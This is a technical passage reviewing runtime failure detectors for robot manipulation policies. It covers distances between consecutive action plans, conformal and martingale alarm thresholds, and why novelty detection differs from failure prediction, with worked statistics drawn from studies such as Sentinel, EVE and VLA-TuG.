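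In this example, squared MMD is the same for a commitment and a return to indecision, while KL(new‖old) is larger for the return to indecision. KL(new‖old) therefore seems to be the better direction for tasks with several good routes. Agia and colleagues used the opposite direction for the chair task, and their experiments do not isolate this effect.

A switch from left to right produces the highest score in the table but may be harmless if the obstacle is still far away. Repeated switching is more worrying, because the robot may drive straight at the obstacle. *VLA-FAIL* (2026), which also compares overlapping plans, treats only persistent replanning as a sign of likely failure. It smooths its score so that each new value has a weight of 10%.

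In the first row of the table, if the policy stays evenly split between left and right, the distribution of its plans does not change and the score is zero. But the robot executes only one chunk from each batch, so it may go left in one cycle and right in the next. STAC would miss this switching unless the movement itself changed the later plans.

### Using the score to trigger an intervention

When the MMD between consecutive plans exceeds a threshold, *EVE* asks a VLM to choose the best of five sampled trajectories drawn over the camera image, and to choose a simple correction, such as moving the gripper left. EVE combines the two answers and steers the policy's next action chunk towards the result during denoising.

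In one simulated rollout, the policy had to put an apple in a drawer but kept opening the drawer only partway. The MMD score rose sharply during one of these attempts. The VLM chose a move to the left, towards the handle, and trajectories that pulled outward. With this guidance, the robot opened the drawer fully and put the apple inside.

The trigger is meant to save time, because each intervention with the largest VLM in the experiments took 11.6 seconds, too long to repeat at every step. An average rollout took 333 seconds, compared with 378 for RoboMonkey, which checks every step but needs only about one second per check.

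EVE raised the average success rate from 67.1% to 72.2% across seven simulated tabletop tasks. On six simulated household tasks, with 1,008 rollouts each, the changes ranged from a loss of 0.4 percentage points to a gain of 2.2, or 22 more successful rollouts. On five tasks for a two-armed robot, the changes ranged from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 3.8.

These figures measure the whole system, so they are weak evidence about the trigger. A capable VLM might improve some rollouts even if the interventions came at random moments. The paper's ablations vary the VLM, the information it receives and the way its advice changes the actions, but do not compare the MMD trigger with another way of timing the interventions. Plots for the six household tasks show different MMD scores for successful and failed rollouts, but the paper does not calculate detection or false-alarm rates from them.

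Unnecessary interventions can also cause failures. Some table-setting rollouts that succeeded without EVE failed when repeated with it switched on, some with excessive collisions. This risk arises when a false alarm changes the robot's actions, whereas one that only stops the robot delays the task.

The paper is also inconsistent about what the trigger measures. Its main text applies the threshold to the running total, as STAC does, while its appendix applies it to the latest comparison alone. A running total never falls unless something resets it, so once it passed the threshold, EVE would intervene in every later cycle. The examples describe interventions after sudden spikes, which fits a threshold on the latest comparison better.

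On the household tasks, the policy replans after every action, an even shorter interval than the two steps at which STAC missed 39% of the failures on PushT. EVE partly compensates by setting thresholds for each kind of task, with lower ones on the household tasks (0.48 to 0.7) than elsewhere (0.8 to 1.05). But a lower threshold cannot separate good rollouts from bad ones if the plans have had no time to diverge.

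### The cost of sampling, and policies without overlapping plans

Generating the chunks takes much more computation than computing the distance between batches. The distance requires about 2,000 similarities for two batches of 32 chunks and about 131,000 for two batches of 256, which a graphics processor can handle quickly. The box policy removes noise over 100 rounds, so generating 32 chunks takes 3,200 evaluations of its network, and 256 chunks would take 25,600. The encoder has to process the observation only once, though, and the graphics processor can generate the chunks in parallel.

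Agia and colleagues call the extra computation negligible for their diffusion policies. But they scored recorded rollouts, so their detection times do not show whether a monitor could run fast enough on a particular robot. The extra computation is less likely to be negligible for a VLA, whose network is much larger. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) ran STAC with 128 chunks on PushT, half the original number, and with 32 in its other simulated benchmark and on real robots. It also compared only the position components of the actions.

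*VLA-FAIL* avoids the extra sampling by comparing each cycle's single chunk with the next. This is practical for real-time control, but one chunk per cycle can't show whether the distribution has changed. If a policy stays evenly split between two routes, half of consecutive pairs will disagree. The single-chunk score would therefore detect a hesitation that STAC misses, but it could also rise because of chance differences between two good plans. *FailureSpot* (2026) uses such disagreements more cautiously, as rough training labels for a detector that it then refines with human annotations.

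Some policies do not produce overlapping plans. OpenVLA outputs one action at a time, so *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) adapted STAC to compare batches of single actions from adjacent time steps. The two batches describe different moments, so a high score means the intended movement has changed abruptly. This also happens whenever a robot stops above an object and starts to lower its gripper. A robot that executes every action in a chunk before planning again has the same problem, because its consecutive plans have no time steps in common.

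## Setting an alarm threshold for a whole execution

To turn a distance between embeddings or action chunks into an alarm, the designer needs a threshold. The textbook method is to fix a significance level, such as 5%, for a single test. But a monitor runs a test at every step of a rollout, on overlapping windows, so a 5% level per test can produce almost any false-alarm rate per rollout.

### Repeated tests on correlated frames

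If a monitor runs 100 independent tests during a normal rollout, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. Over the 30 cycles of the box-closing task, the chance would still be 79%.

Successive tests are correlated, because a window of ten embeddings that moves forward by one keeps nine of them. If one test raises a false alarm, the next probably will too. False alarms therefore cluster, and fewer rollouts contain one than if the tests were independent. If all 100 tests always agreed, only 5% of normal rollouts would have an alarm.

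Correlation within a window also makes each test less reliable. Suppose each embedding is a single Gaussian value, and values k steps apart have a correlation of 0.9^k. The average of ten successive values then has 7.3 times the variance of an average of ten independent values, so the window estimates the mean about as precisely as 1.4 independent observations would. A test of the mean that assumes independence, with a nominal level of 5%, would reject 47% of normal windows. A permutation test has a similar problem, because shuffling breaks up runs of similar values, so the shuffled windows vary less than real ones.

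The simplest correction for repeated testing is to divide the significance level by the number of tests. With 100 tests per rollout, a level of 0.05/100 = 0.0005 per test keeps the false-alarm rate per rollout at or below 5%, even if the tests are correlated with each other. But this works only if each test is valid on its own, and correlated frames within a test make it invalid.

### Frequent warnings from an accurate score

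Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, measured how often a threshold set on individual steps can raise warnings. They ran the OpenVLA policy on five simulated tasks, for 100 episodes with ordinary images and 100 with a black rectangle over part of each image. The rectangle reduced the success rate from 57% to 17%. They recorded one internal vector per step and trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, to recognise the steps just before a failure.

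In the failed episodes with the rectangle, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.972 for the last 15 steps before failure. A score based on how much the actions varied when the image moved slightly had an AUROC of 0.496, which is no better than guessing.

Mahato and Ren set the warning threshold at the 95th percentile of the step scores in a run with ordinary images. On that same run, the monitor issued an average of 3.32 separate warnings per episode. About 5% of steps exceed such a threshold by definition, which would be 15 steps in a 300-step episode. The average of 3.32 is not a false-alarm rate, because OpenVLA failed in 43 of the 100 episodes with ordinary images and some warnings may be correct. The robot also executed a dummy action while a warning was active, which could change the rest of the episode.

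A detector with a high AUROC can still give many false warnings, because AUROC does not depend on how rare the steps before a failure are. If they make up 3% of all steps and a threshold catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the others, only 36% of the warnings will be correct. Mahato and Ren also computed the area under the precision-recall curve, which does depend on how rare these steps are, and it was only 0.352.

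The AUROC itself may be inflated. The steps the classifier must recognise come at the end of the period before a failure, so a score based only on elapsed time could rank many of them correctly. The classifier's training and test episodes also shared tasks and starting states. On failed episodes with shifted camera images, its AUROC was 0.689. Mahato and Ren therefore present their result as a separation found in hindsight, not as prediction on new episodes.

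### Thinning and block permutation

Thinning reduces correlation by keeping only some of the frames. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, the correlation is still 0.35 between values ten steps apart, and it falls to 0.04 at 30 steps. In a task with 30 cycles, thinning this far leaves one embedding per rollout. Luo and colleagues do this in their simulation of an aircraft taxiing along a runway, picking one random image from each run of about 30 images. They reason that several unusual images from one run may be no more evidence of a lasting change than a single one. Thinning therefore works better for comparing many rollouts than for monitoring one.

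Block permutation keeps all the frames but shuffles them in blocks of consecutive frames, which preserves the correlation within each block. This leaves fewer possible arrangements. If the test window is one block of ten embeddings and the reference consists of 20 such blocks, there are 21 arrangements, and the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. The blocks must be long compared with the time over which the correlation fades. Blocks from different task phases also aren't interchangeable.

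Thinning and block permutation can make a single test more reliable when observations are correlated, but they don't correct for running the test repeatedly. Treating each rollout as one block and making one decision per rollout avoids both problems.

### A threshold from the highest score of each rollout

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that compare a new score with scores from earlier examples by rank. A designer can use it to set a threshold as follows:

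1. Collect M successful rollouts in familiar conditions, separate from those in the reference sample. These are the calibration rollouts.
2. Run the monitor on each one and record its highest score. With MMD, this is the largest distance that any window in the rollout reached.
3. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate δ and sort the M highest scores. The threshold is the ⌈(M+1)(1−δ)⌉-th smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
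4. In use, raise an alarm whenever the score exceeds the threshold.

The proof assumes that the calibration rollouts and a new successful rollout are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the M + 1 rollouts is equally likely. If there are no ties, the new rollout's highest score is then equally likely to have any of the M + 1 ranks. If the threshold is the kth smallest calibration score, the new score exceeds it only by being among the top M + 1 − k of all M + 1 scores, which has probability (M + 1 − k)/(M + 1). Because k is at least (M + 1)(1 − δ), this probability is at most δ, and ties can only lower it.

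The monitor raises an alarm during a rollout exactly when the rollout's highest score exceeds the threshold. The bound therefore covers the whole rollout, regardless of how many tests the monitor runs or how correlated the frames are. It also holds for any score, including KL divergence and Mahalanobis distance, so the designer doesn't need to know how the score varies in normal conditions.

For δ = 5% and 50 calibration rollouts, 51 × 0.95 is 48.45, which rounds up to 49, so the threshold is the 49th smallest score. With 19 rollouts, 20 × 0.95 is exactly 19, and the threshold is the highest score. With fewer than 19, the formula gives a rank larger than the number of scores. With ten rollouts, the lowest limit a designer can guarantee on the false-alarm rate is 1/11, by using the highest score as the threshold.

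| Calibration rollouts | Position of the threshold | Guaranteed limit on the false-alarm rate | Chance that the actual rate exceeds 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10th (highest) | 9.1% | 35% |
| 19 | 19th (highest) | 5.0% | 14% |
| 50 | 49th | 3.9% | 3% |
| 100 | 96th | 5.0% | 2% |

The last column is needed because the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have collected. One set of ten rollouts may happen to contain only low scores, which makes the threshold too low for as long as the monitor uses it. With 19 rollouts, the average false-alarm rate is 5%, but about one calibration set in seven gives a rate above 10%.

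### The guarantee in Sentinel

Agia and colleagues prove the same bound for STAC, the part of Sentinel that compares consecutive action plans. They use each rollout's final running total instead of its highest. The two are the same if no distance added to the total is negative, as the proof assumes. The unbiased estimate of squared MMD can be negative, so a designer who uses it should record the highest total reached.

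The proposition in Agia and colleagues' appendix uses the ⌈(M+1)(1−δ)⌉-th smallest score, but the main text describes a plain 95% quantile. With 50 rollouts, the plain quantile is the 48th smallest score, which limits the false-alarm rate to 3/51, or 5.9%, instead of 3.9%. This difference is small. On familiar boxes, the measured false-alarm rate was 6% with MMD, 10% with KL(new‖old) and 5% with KL(old‖new), against a target of 5%. Agia and colleagues note that the bound need not hold exactly in an experiment with few random seeds.

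The proposition can't support a 5% limit on false alarms for the real chair-pushing task, which had ten calibration rollouts. Because 11 × 0.95 is 10.45, which rounds up to 11, the threshold would have to be the 11th smallest of ten scores. No such score exists, so the threshold would be infinite and the monitor would never raise an alarm. The finite threshold used in the experiment could guarantee a limit of 9.1% at best. The monitor raised one false alarm in ten successful rollouts, which is consistent with that limit, but ten rollouts are too few to check it. A monitor with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would have a 40% chance of raising at least one false alarm in ten successful rollouts.

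The guarantee covers only rollouts like those used for calibration. Agia and colleagues removed simulated successes in which the policy behaved unacceptably, for example with jitter, so the limit on false alarms applies only to new successes that would pass the same inspection. To avoid collecting rollouts, they also tried calibrating on the demonstrations, but the false-alarm rate rose significantly. The policy's executions differ from the demonstrations, so the two are not exchangeable.

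### Thresholds that vary over time

Because normal scores vary within a rollout, Xu and colleagues use a threshold that changes with time in their method, FAIL-Detect. They divide the successful calibration rollouts into two groups. From the first, they compute the mean score at each time step and, in all their simulations, a measure of how far scores usually stray from that mean. For each rollout in the second group, they find the largest excess over the mean at any time step, divided by the usual deviation at that step. The 95% quantile of these largest excesses is a multiplier, h, and the threshold at each time step is

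threshold = mean score + h × usual deviation

Suppose the mean score is 2 during reaching and 8 during grasping, with usual deviations of 0.5 and 1. If h is 2, the threshold is 3 during reaching and 10 during grasping. A score of 5 during reaching would raise an alarm, but a constant threshold of 10 would miss it.

This is the conformal procedure applied to a rescaled score, because it still reduces each rollout in the second group to its largest excess. It therefore offers the same kind of guarantee, that a new successful rollout has at least a 95% probability of staying below the threshold from start to finish. For this to hold, two details in the paper's appendix need correcting. The formula for the excess subtracts the score from the mean, which would measure drops below the mean, and the quantile lacks the adjustment from M to M + 1.

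That adjustment matters for the real robot, where the second group contained between 12 and 23 rollouts. In five of the eight settings it had fewer than 19, too few to guarantee a false-alarm rate of 5%. With 12 rollouts, the lowest rate that can be guaranteed is 1/13, or 7.7%. When Xu and colleagues raised the significance level from 1% to 10% in simulation, detections and false alarms both increased, as expected. The level had much less effect on the real robot, because with so few rollouts many levels give the same threshold.

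They also tested a time-varying threshold with STAC. In a simulated task in which the robot places a square nut on a peg, successful rollouts took 151 steps on average. STAC's average detection time was 352 steps with its usual constant threshold and 119 with the time-varying one. Detection became faster in all eight simulated settings. Because a running total keeps growing, a constant threshold must be high enough to allow for the totals at the end of long successful rollouts, which makes it hard to exceed early on. But weighted accuracy, which combines the detection rate with the share of successes without an alarm, rose in only five settings and fell in three.

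A time-varying threshold depends on elapsed time rather than task phase, so a robot that is merely slow may raise a false alarm. The same can happen when the reference is matched by time. Including slow but successful executions in the calibration data reduces this risk, but it also raises the threshold around the change of phase, which makes real problems there harder to detect.

### Martingale alarms

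A martingale is a sequence of random values in which the expected next value, given all the values so far, equals the current one. A gambler's money in a fair game is an example. If a martingale starts at 1 and never becomes negative, the probability that it ever reaches a level C is at most 1/C. A monitor can construct a sequence that is such a martingale under normal conditions and grows quickly otherwise. If the monitor raises an alarm when the sequence reaches 100, the probability that it ever does so under normal conditions is at most 1%, no matter how long it runs.

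Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, build a martingale from p-values for single camera images. The p-value of an image is the share of calibration images with a novelty score at least as high. One version of the martingale multiplies its current value by 0.5/√p for each new image. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5, while a p-value of 1 halves it. The factor averages 1 when p-values are evenly spread between 0 and 1, so the martingale's expected value stays constant if the images are also independent. Cai and Koutsoukos average over many versions of this rule.

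Correlated images can push the martingale over the threshold even when each is only mildly unusual. An image with a p-value of 0.1 multiplies the value by 1.58. If the robot stays still and the next ten images are nearly identical, the martingale reaches 154, above the threshold of 100. Cai and Koutsoukos recognise that the value would keep growing on correlated images even in familiar conditions, so one of their detectors uses only the last 5, 10 or 20 images. The p-values within such a window may still not be independent.

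They tested this detector on a simulated emergency braking system, using 108 episodes with light rain like that in the training data and 92 with heavier rain. They searched for alarm thresholds that would give an average delay of less than 25 images. With a window of ten, one threshold gave one false alarm in the 108 normal episodes and an average delay of 14.4 images, or 0.7 seconds. A higher threshold gave no false alarms and a delay of 0.9 seconds. The detector caught all 92 episodes with heavier rain.

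These results are good, but they come with no guarantee for a whole episode. With a window of 20 images, the lower threshold corresponds to a martingale value of about nine million, if the paper uses natural logarithms. If the images were independent, fewer than one in nine million normal windows would exceed that value. The detector still raised a false alarm in one of the 108 normal episodes, probably because the images were correlated.

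Luo and colleagues avoid the problem by treating an entire episode as one observation. After each episode, they pair an image from it with an image from earlier episodes, and a neural network guesses which is more recent. If conditions haven't changed, the network is right half the time, however well it is trained. Each correct guess multiplies the martingale by 1.46, and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.54. With an alarm threshold of 100, the chance of any false alarm during the deployment is at most 1%. Two of 300 simulated trials without a change produced a false alarm.

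By comparison, a conformal threshold with a 5% limit allows about 50 false alarms in 1,000 successful rollouts. The stronger guarantee delays the alarm, since reaching 100 takes at least 13 correct guesses, one per episode. The alarm came after an average of 14 episodes when daylight gradually faded, and after 22 when the camera angle changed. In a test with a real robot that docked with a target, Luo and colleagues covered a little more of the target after every episode. The alarm came at episode 21, and the robot first failed at episode 30. The method can warn an operator that a camera is slipping or a sensor is wearing out, but Luo and colleagues do not intend it to stop a robot during an episode.

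### Limiting missed failures as well

A threshold calibrated only on successful rollouts limits false alarms but not missed failures. For example, a monitor could ignore the robot and use random numbers as its scores. With 50 calibration rollouts and rollouts of similar length, the conformal threshold would still limit its false-alarm rate to 3.9%, but the monitor would also detect only 3.9% of failures. Agia and colleagues point out that guaranteeing detection requires either failure data or assumptions about what failures look like.

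They also suggest that any warning is likely to be justified if the false-alarm rate is low, but this also depends on how often the policy fails and how many failures the monitor detects. Suppose the false-alarm rate is 5% and the detection rate is 90%. If the policy fails in 10% of rollouts, 67% of the rollouts with an alarm will be failures. If it fails in 1%, only 15% will be. The random-number monitor's alarms are independent of the outcome.

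*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* presents VLA-TuG, a detector with limits on both false alarms and missed failures. A small neural network takes a VLA's embeddings in sequence and outputs a failure score at each step. It is trained on both successful and failed rollouts. In each failed rollout, people mark the moment when the robot makes an obvious mistake or is so stuck that someone should intervene. The best training method uses only the part of a failed rollout before that moment, so that the network learns what precedes a failure. A detection counts only if the alarm comes no later than the marked moment.

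VLA-TuG sets its threshold with Learn-then-Test. For each candidate threshold, this method tests the null hypothesis that the false-alarm rate is too high or the early detection rate is too low. It keeps the thresholds for which the calibration data reject this hypothesis, and the designer uses the one with the highest early detection rate. With a chosen probability, such as 95%, every threshold kept meets both limits. This guarantee is stronger than that of the basic conformal procedure, which holds only on average over calibration sets. But if the score separates successes from failures poorly, the method may keep none of the thresholds.

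The guarantee also takes more data. To show with 95% confidence that one threshold, fixed in advance, has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, the designer needs 59 successful rollouts with no false alarms, or 93 with one. Showing with the same confidence that it detects at least 90% of failures in time takes 29 failed rollouts with no misses, or 46 with one. Comparing many thresholds usually takes more rollouts. A policy that fails in 9% of rollouts, as Agia's policy did with familiar boxes, needs about 320 rollouts to produce 29 failures. On a real robot, some of those failures may also cause damage. The dataset behind VLA-TuG has 3,180 annotated episodes and is mostly a resource for training and testing such detectors across many tasks.

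When VLA-TuG found a threshold that met both limits on the calibration data, both limits also held in every test run on the same tasks. For the other detectors, they held in 57% to 71% of runs. On tasks that were not in the calibration data, the limit on false alarms held in 40% to 86% of VLA-TuG's runs, compared with 0% to 21% for the others. The paper's abstract gives the 86% figure for both limits, while its introduction gives it only for false alarms. The formal guarantee does not extend to new tasks, because their rollouts are not exchangeable with the calibration rollouts.

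## Unfamiliar observations that do no harm

A threshold set on familiar rollouts limits false alarms only while conditions stay familiar. If someone hangs new wallpaper behind the robot, the camera images and their embeddings change, but the policy may still close a box as well as before. If a two-sample test then raises an alarm, it has correctly detected a change in the observations but wrongly predicted failure. Agia and colleagues point out that calibrating on successes in familiar conditions cannot rule out such alarms.

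### Why more data makes the problem worse

An MMD test with a characteristic kernel is consistent, meaning that its power approaches 100% for any fixed difference as the samples grow. This is normally a reason to use it. Suppose the wallpaper produces a true squared MMD of 0.01, and chance differences between two samples of n independent embeddings are typically about 0.5/n. With ten embeddings per sample, chance differences are around 0.05, so the test will probably miss the wallpaper's effect. With 1,000, they are around 0.0005, and the test will almost certainly reject the null hypothesis, even though the wallpaper is no more dangerous than before.

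Lowering the significance level only postpones this, because the level limits rejections only when the distributions are identical, and here they differ. A designer can instead test whether the squared MMD exceeds a positive allowance, and a threshold learned from successful rollouts works in much the same way. But an allowance treats all differences of the same size alike. New wallpaper may alter most of the image without affecting the task, while a lid hinge a centimetre out of place may affect the task but hardly change the embedding.

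### Embedding distance on the box and PushT tasks

In Agia and colleagues' 2024 box-closing experiment, novelty detectors did not work as failure detectors. The policy closed 41% of the unfamiliar boxes, but detectors using three different encoders flagged every one of those successes.

| Encoder | Detection rate, familiar boxes | False-alarm rate, familiar boxes | Detection rate, unfamiliar boxes | False-alarm rate, unfamiliar boxes | Mean detection time, unfamiliar boxes |
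|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's own | 25% | 2% | 100% | 100% | 1.6 s |
| CLIP | 100% | 5% | 100% | 100% | 8.2 s |
| ResNet-18 | 100% | 5% | 100% | 100% | 15.5 s |

Across all boxes, the detectors caught 94% to 100% of failures and raised false alarms in 30% to 32% of successes. A monitor that flagged every unfamiliar box and nothing else would get similar results. STAC, which compares the policy's successive plans, flagged only 7% of the unfamiliar successes when it used MMD.

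Each of the three embedding detectors summed the Mahalanobis distances of single embeddings over the rollout, and none computed MMD or KL divergence. An MMD test might have produced different figures, but it would still have compared only embeddings. Agia and colleagues object that these detectors are not "policy aware", because they measure how unusual a state is without any information about how the policy behaves in it.

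The running total may also have contributed to the false alarms. With the policy's encoder, the total took only about two cycles to pass a threshold meant for a whole rollout, so the unfamiliar boxes must have raised the distances greatly. With ResNet-18, the total took 15.5 seconds to pass the threshold, compared with 17.9 seconds in failed rollouts with familiar boxes, which suggests that the distances were only slightly larger than usual. In some successful rollouts with unfamiliar boxes, the total may have passed the threshold partly because the rollouts took longer. Duration probably doesn't explain all the false alarms, since STAC also adds up its scores.

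Embedding distance did well on PushT, even though Agia and colleagues changed the size and proportions of the T-shaped block, a change similar to resizing the box. They say only that unusual states happened to coincide with failure in this task. The reason may be that the policy tended to fail by getting stuck with the block over the target but turned the wrong way. A robot stuck there keeps producing embeddings that successful rollouts seldom contain, which adds to the total distance, whereas a success ends the rollout and stops the total from growing. In the box task, by contrast, an unfamiliar box looks unfamiliar from the first frame, whether or not the lids eventually close.

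How well novelty predicts failure also depends on how often the policy succeeds in unfamiliar conditions. In another of their simulated tasks, covering an object with a cloth, the policy succeeded in 98% of rollouts when the object was in a familiar position and 3% when it was not, so an alarm for every unfamiliar position would almost always have been justified. The table below extends the earlier example of a monitor that flags every unfamiliar rollout and no others, again with 100 familiar and 100 unfamiliar rollouts and a 91% success rate in familiar conditions.

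| Success rate in unfamiliar conditions | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 92% | 3% |
| 41% | 87% | 31% |
| 80% | 69% | 47% |
| 91% | 50% | 50% |

A perfect novelty detector therefore becomes a worse failure detector as the policy generalises better. In the last row, the policy is equally likely to fail whether or not the detector raises an alarm.

### Which changes matter to a VLA

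Results from Ruiz and colleagues show why a list of harmless changes to ignore, made in advance, would be unreliable. They measured how often the VLA Pi0 succeeded under each type of alteration in LIBERO-Plus, testing each task just after the model had learned it. The Spatial, Object and Goal suites mainly vary the object's starting place, the object itself and the goal, respectively, while LIBERO-10 varies all of these and the surroundings.

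| Alteration | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 91% | 72% | 56% |
| Lighting | 86% | 87% | 63% | 38% |
| Sensor noise | 61% | 76% | 64% | 16% |
| Background | 51% | 74% | 55% | 10% |
| Object layout | 54% | 61% | 45% | 21% |
| Camera position | 46% | 68% | 48% | 9% |
| Instruction wording | 41% | 57% | 25% | 11% |
| Robot starting position | 26% | 21% | 26% | 22% |

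Changing the lighting lowered the success rate the least in three suites and nearly the least in Goal. The drop was four percentage points in Object but 18 in LIBERO-10, so even lighting changes are not harmless everywhere. A new background lowered the success rate by at least 17 points in every suite.

The apparent gain from new lighting in Spatial is probably sampling noise. In each suite, one task had only four lighting scenes, so a single success or failure among them moves the suite's average by 2.5 points. Some tasks also had few scenes with background changes. All the figures come from one training run, and Ruiz and colleagues did not compare them with their MMD values.

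Which unfamiliar observations are harmless also varies between policies. *VLA-Scope* tested OpenVLA on the Spatial tasks with the same seven types of alteration. OpenVLA failed in 27.5% of rollouts with new object layouts and 77.5% of those with new camera positions, while Pi0 failed in 46% and 54%, respectively. The two studies chose their scenes differently, which may explain part of the difference.

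### Detecting the shift first and predicting failure second

*VLA-Scope* treats detecting unfamiliar inputs and predicting failure as separate tasks. Before the robot moves, one classifier flags unfamiliar inputs and another assigns them to one of the seven types, with 91% accuracy. A risk model then updates its estimate of failure after every action from the tenth onwards.

The test data included 1,400 rollouts in altered conditions, of which 751 succeeded. The first classifier flagged 93% of the failures among them, but also 77% of the successes. It detected unfamiliar inputs well, with an AUROC of 0.945. A simpler score, the similarity to the nearest familiar example, reached 0.818 without training on any altered scenes.

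The risk model distinguishes failures from successes much better. After 60 actions, 71% of the rollouts that went on to fail had a predicted risk of failure of at least 50%, compared with 12.5% of those that went on to succeed. Most of the information behind these predictions came from watching the robot. The risk model's AUROC rose from 0.69 after ten actions to 0.85 after 60, while a model that knew only the predicted type of change reached 0.67.

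Those error rates describe the risk estimate at a single moment. If the monitor had raised an alarm the first time the risk reached 50%, it would have caught 84% of the failures by the 60th action, but it would also have raised false alarms in 51% of the successes. In one false alarm under changed lighting, the robot paused while grasping, then secured the object and finished the task. Calibrating the threshold on the highest risk in each successful rollout would reduce false alarms, but the monitor would also miss more failures.

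If the first stage classifies an input as familiar, the system computes no risk estimate. This happened in 45 of the 649 failures. The system also needs failed rollouts to train the risk model.

Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret's *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* avoids the need for failure data by using a vision-language model to determine whether an anomaly matters. Their system, FIDeL, divides each camera image into patches and compares the patches' features with those from demonstrations at the most similar moment of the task. If enough patches differ by more than their thresholds, the model receives a description of the task, the current image, a matching image from a demonstration and a map of the suspicious regions. It classifies the anomaly as harmless or as a failure. Stray screws on the workbench or a person walking past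 should not stop the robot, but a dropped soldering iron should.

On a real soldering task, Rolland and colleagues first scored the anomaly detector without the filter. When they counted harmless anomalies as normal, the share of normal frames that it correctly did not flag fell by 23 percentage points. With the filter, the system flagged 85.8% of failure frames and did not flag 74.8% of the others. These are rates per frame, so little can be inferred from them about how many successful rollouts would contain an alarm. The filter also dismissed a few real failures, and it takes a lot of computation if the detector uses it often. FIDeL also allows masking parts of the image that cannot affect the task, which takes less computation. Masking would be enough for the wallpaper, provided the policy is insensitive to it.

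### Testing performance instead of observations

A more radical solution is to count a change as a shift only if the policy performs worse. Farid, Veer and Majumdar take this approach in *Task-Driven Out-of-Distribution Detection with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2022), and *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* develops it further. They train the policy with a method based on PAC-Bayes theory, which gives an upper bound that holds, with a chosen high probability, on the policy's expected cost in environments like those used for training. If the policy does significantly worse than the bound in new environments, those environments probably come from a different distribution. The method limits both false alarms and missed shifts. Its tests included a drone avoiding obstacles in wind and at varying obstacle densities.

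The drawback is that the robot has to attempt the task several times. As a simplified example, suppose the policy is guaranteed to fail in at most 10% of environments. If it fails in three of the first four new ones, the p-value is 0.004, which is strong evidence of a shift. At a significance level of 0.05, six attempts would give about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate to 59%, the rate for unfamiliar boxes. Detecting a rise to 20% with the same power would take about 80 attempts.

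Some of those attempts have to fail before the test can reject, so the method cannot prevent the first accident. It is better suited to deciding whether to keep using a robot in a new warehouse than to stopping an arm within seconds. It also relies on a performance bound, which diffusion policies and VLAs do not normally come with. An operator could estimate one from test rollouts, but this would take even more rollouts.

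### When a harmless alarm is worth raising

Agia and colleagues consider a monitor impractical if it often raises false alarms, but that depends on how much is lost when an alarm stops the robot. If stopping always prevents the failure, it has a lower expected loss than continuing whenever the probability of failure exceeds the loss from a stop divided by the loss from a failure.

For the box, suppose that a stop is a fifth as bad as a failure. Stopping for 100 unfamiliar boxes is then as bad as 20 failures, while letting the policy continue leads to 59. The novelty alarm is well worth having, even though 41 of the 100 stops are unnecessary. With familiar boxes the policy fails only 9% of the time, so the operator should let it run. If a stop were less than 9% as bad as a failure, it would be better to stop for every box, and the alarm would add nothing. In the Object suite, Pi0 fails 13%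 of the time under new lighting and 9% under familiar lighting, so a novelty alarm helps only if a stop is between 9% and 13% as bad as a failure.

This calculation requires the failure rate in the unfamiliar conditions, which nobody knows when the robot first encounters them. Even after three successes in three attempts, a failure rate as high as 63% is compatible with the data at the 95% confidence level. Where a failure could injure someone and a stop takes a minute of an operator's time, it is reasonable to stop for anything unfamiliar until there is better evidence.

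Stopping can sometimes cause problems. An arm above an empty table can usually wait, but a drone in wind or an arm carrying a full pan may need a safe way to finish its task. Repeated alarms for the same harmless change are easier to avoid. Once an engineer has checked that the policy works with the new wallpaper, they can add successful rollouts recorded in front of it to the reference sample and the calibration set. The monitor will then no longer flag the wallpaper as unfamiliar.

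## Failures the tests cannot see

A monitor can also miss a failure because every observation looks normal. Adding reference data doesn't help, since the reference sample already covers what the robot observes. A different sensor, embedding or window would expose some of these failures. For others, no test on the same data can do better than chance.

### When the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate

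Let S be the highest score that a monitor computes during a rollout, and let t be the alarm threshold. Then

detection rate = P(S > t | failure)

false-alarm rate = P(S > t | success)

If S has the same distribution in failed and successful rollouts, these two probabilities are equal for every t.

The monitor computes S from the embeddings alone. If the sequence of embeddings over a whole rollout has the same distribution in failures and successes, then so does S, and a new kernel or estimator can't change that. More data doesn't help either, because the true MMD between failed and successful rollouts is zero in this case, and a larger sample only estimates zero more precisely.

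Suppose a robot attempts 1,000 familiar boxes and fails on 90 of them, and the threshold gives a false-alarm rate of 5%. If the failures look like the successes, the monitor will flag 5% of each group, or 4.5 failures and 45.5 successes on average. Only 9% of its alarms are correct, which matches the robot's overall failure rate, so the monitor does no better than stopping rollouts at random. Lowering the threshold until the false-alarm rate is 20% gives 18 detected failures and 182 false alarms on average, and the share of correct alarms is still 9%.

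Usually only some failures look normal. If 40% do, and the monitor detects all the others, its detection rate at a 5% false-alarm rate is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 62%. To detect 90% of failures, it would have to flag three quarters of the normal-looking ones, and therefore three quarters of the successes too.

### Failures under training conditions

Failure rates under training conditions vary widely between recent studies. Ruiz and colleagues (2026) found that Pi0 failed in 9% of unaltered rollouts in the Object suite and 44% in LIBERO-10. In Mahato and Ren's study (2026), OpenVLA failed in 43 of 100 ordinary episodes. In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (2025), He, Liu and colleagues trained a diffusion policy that grasped a cup at all 30 positions in its training data. These rates are upper limits on in-distribution failure, since some failed rollouts may have drifted into unfamiliar states.

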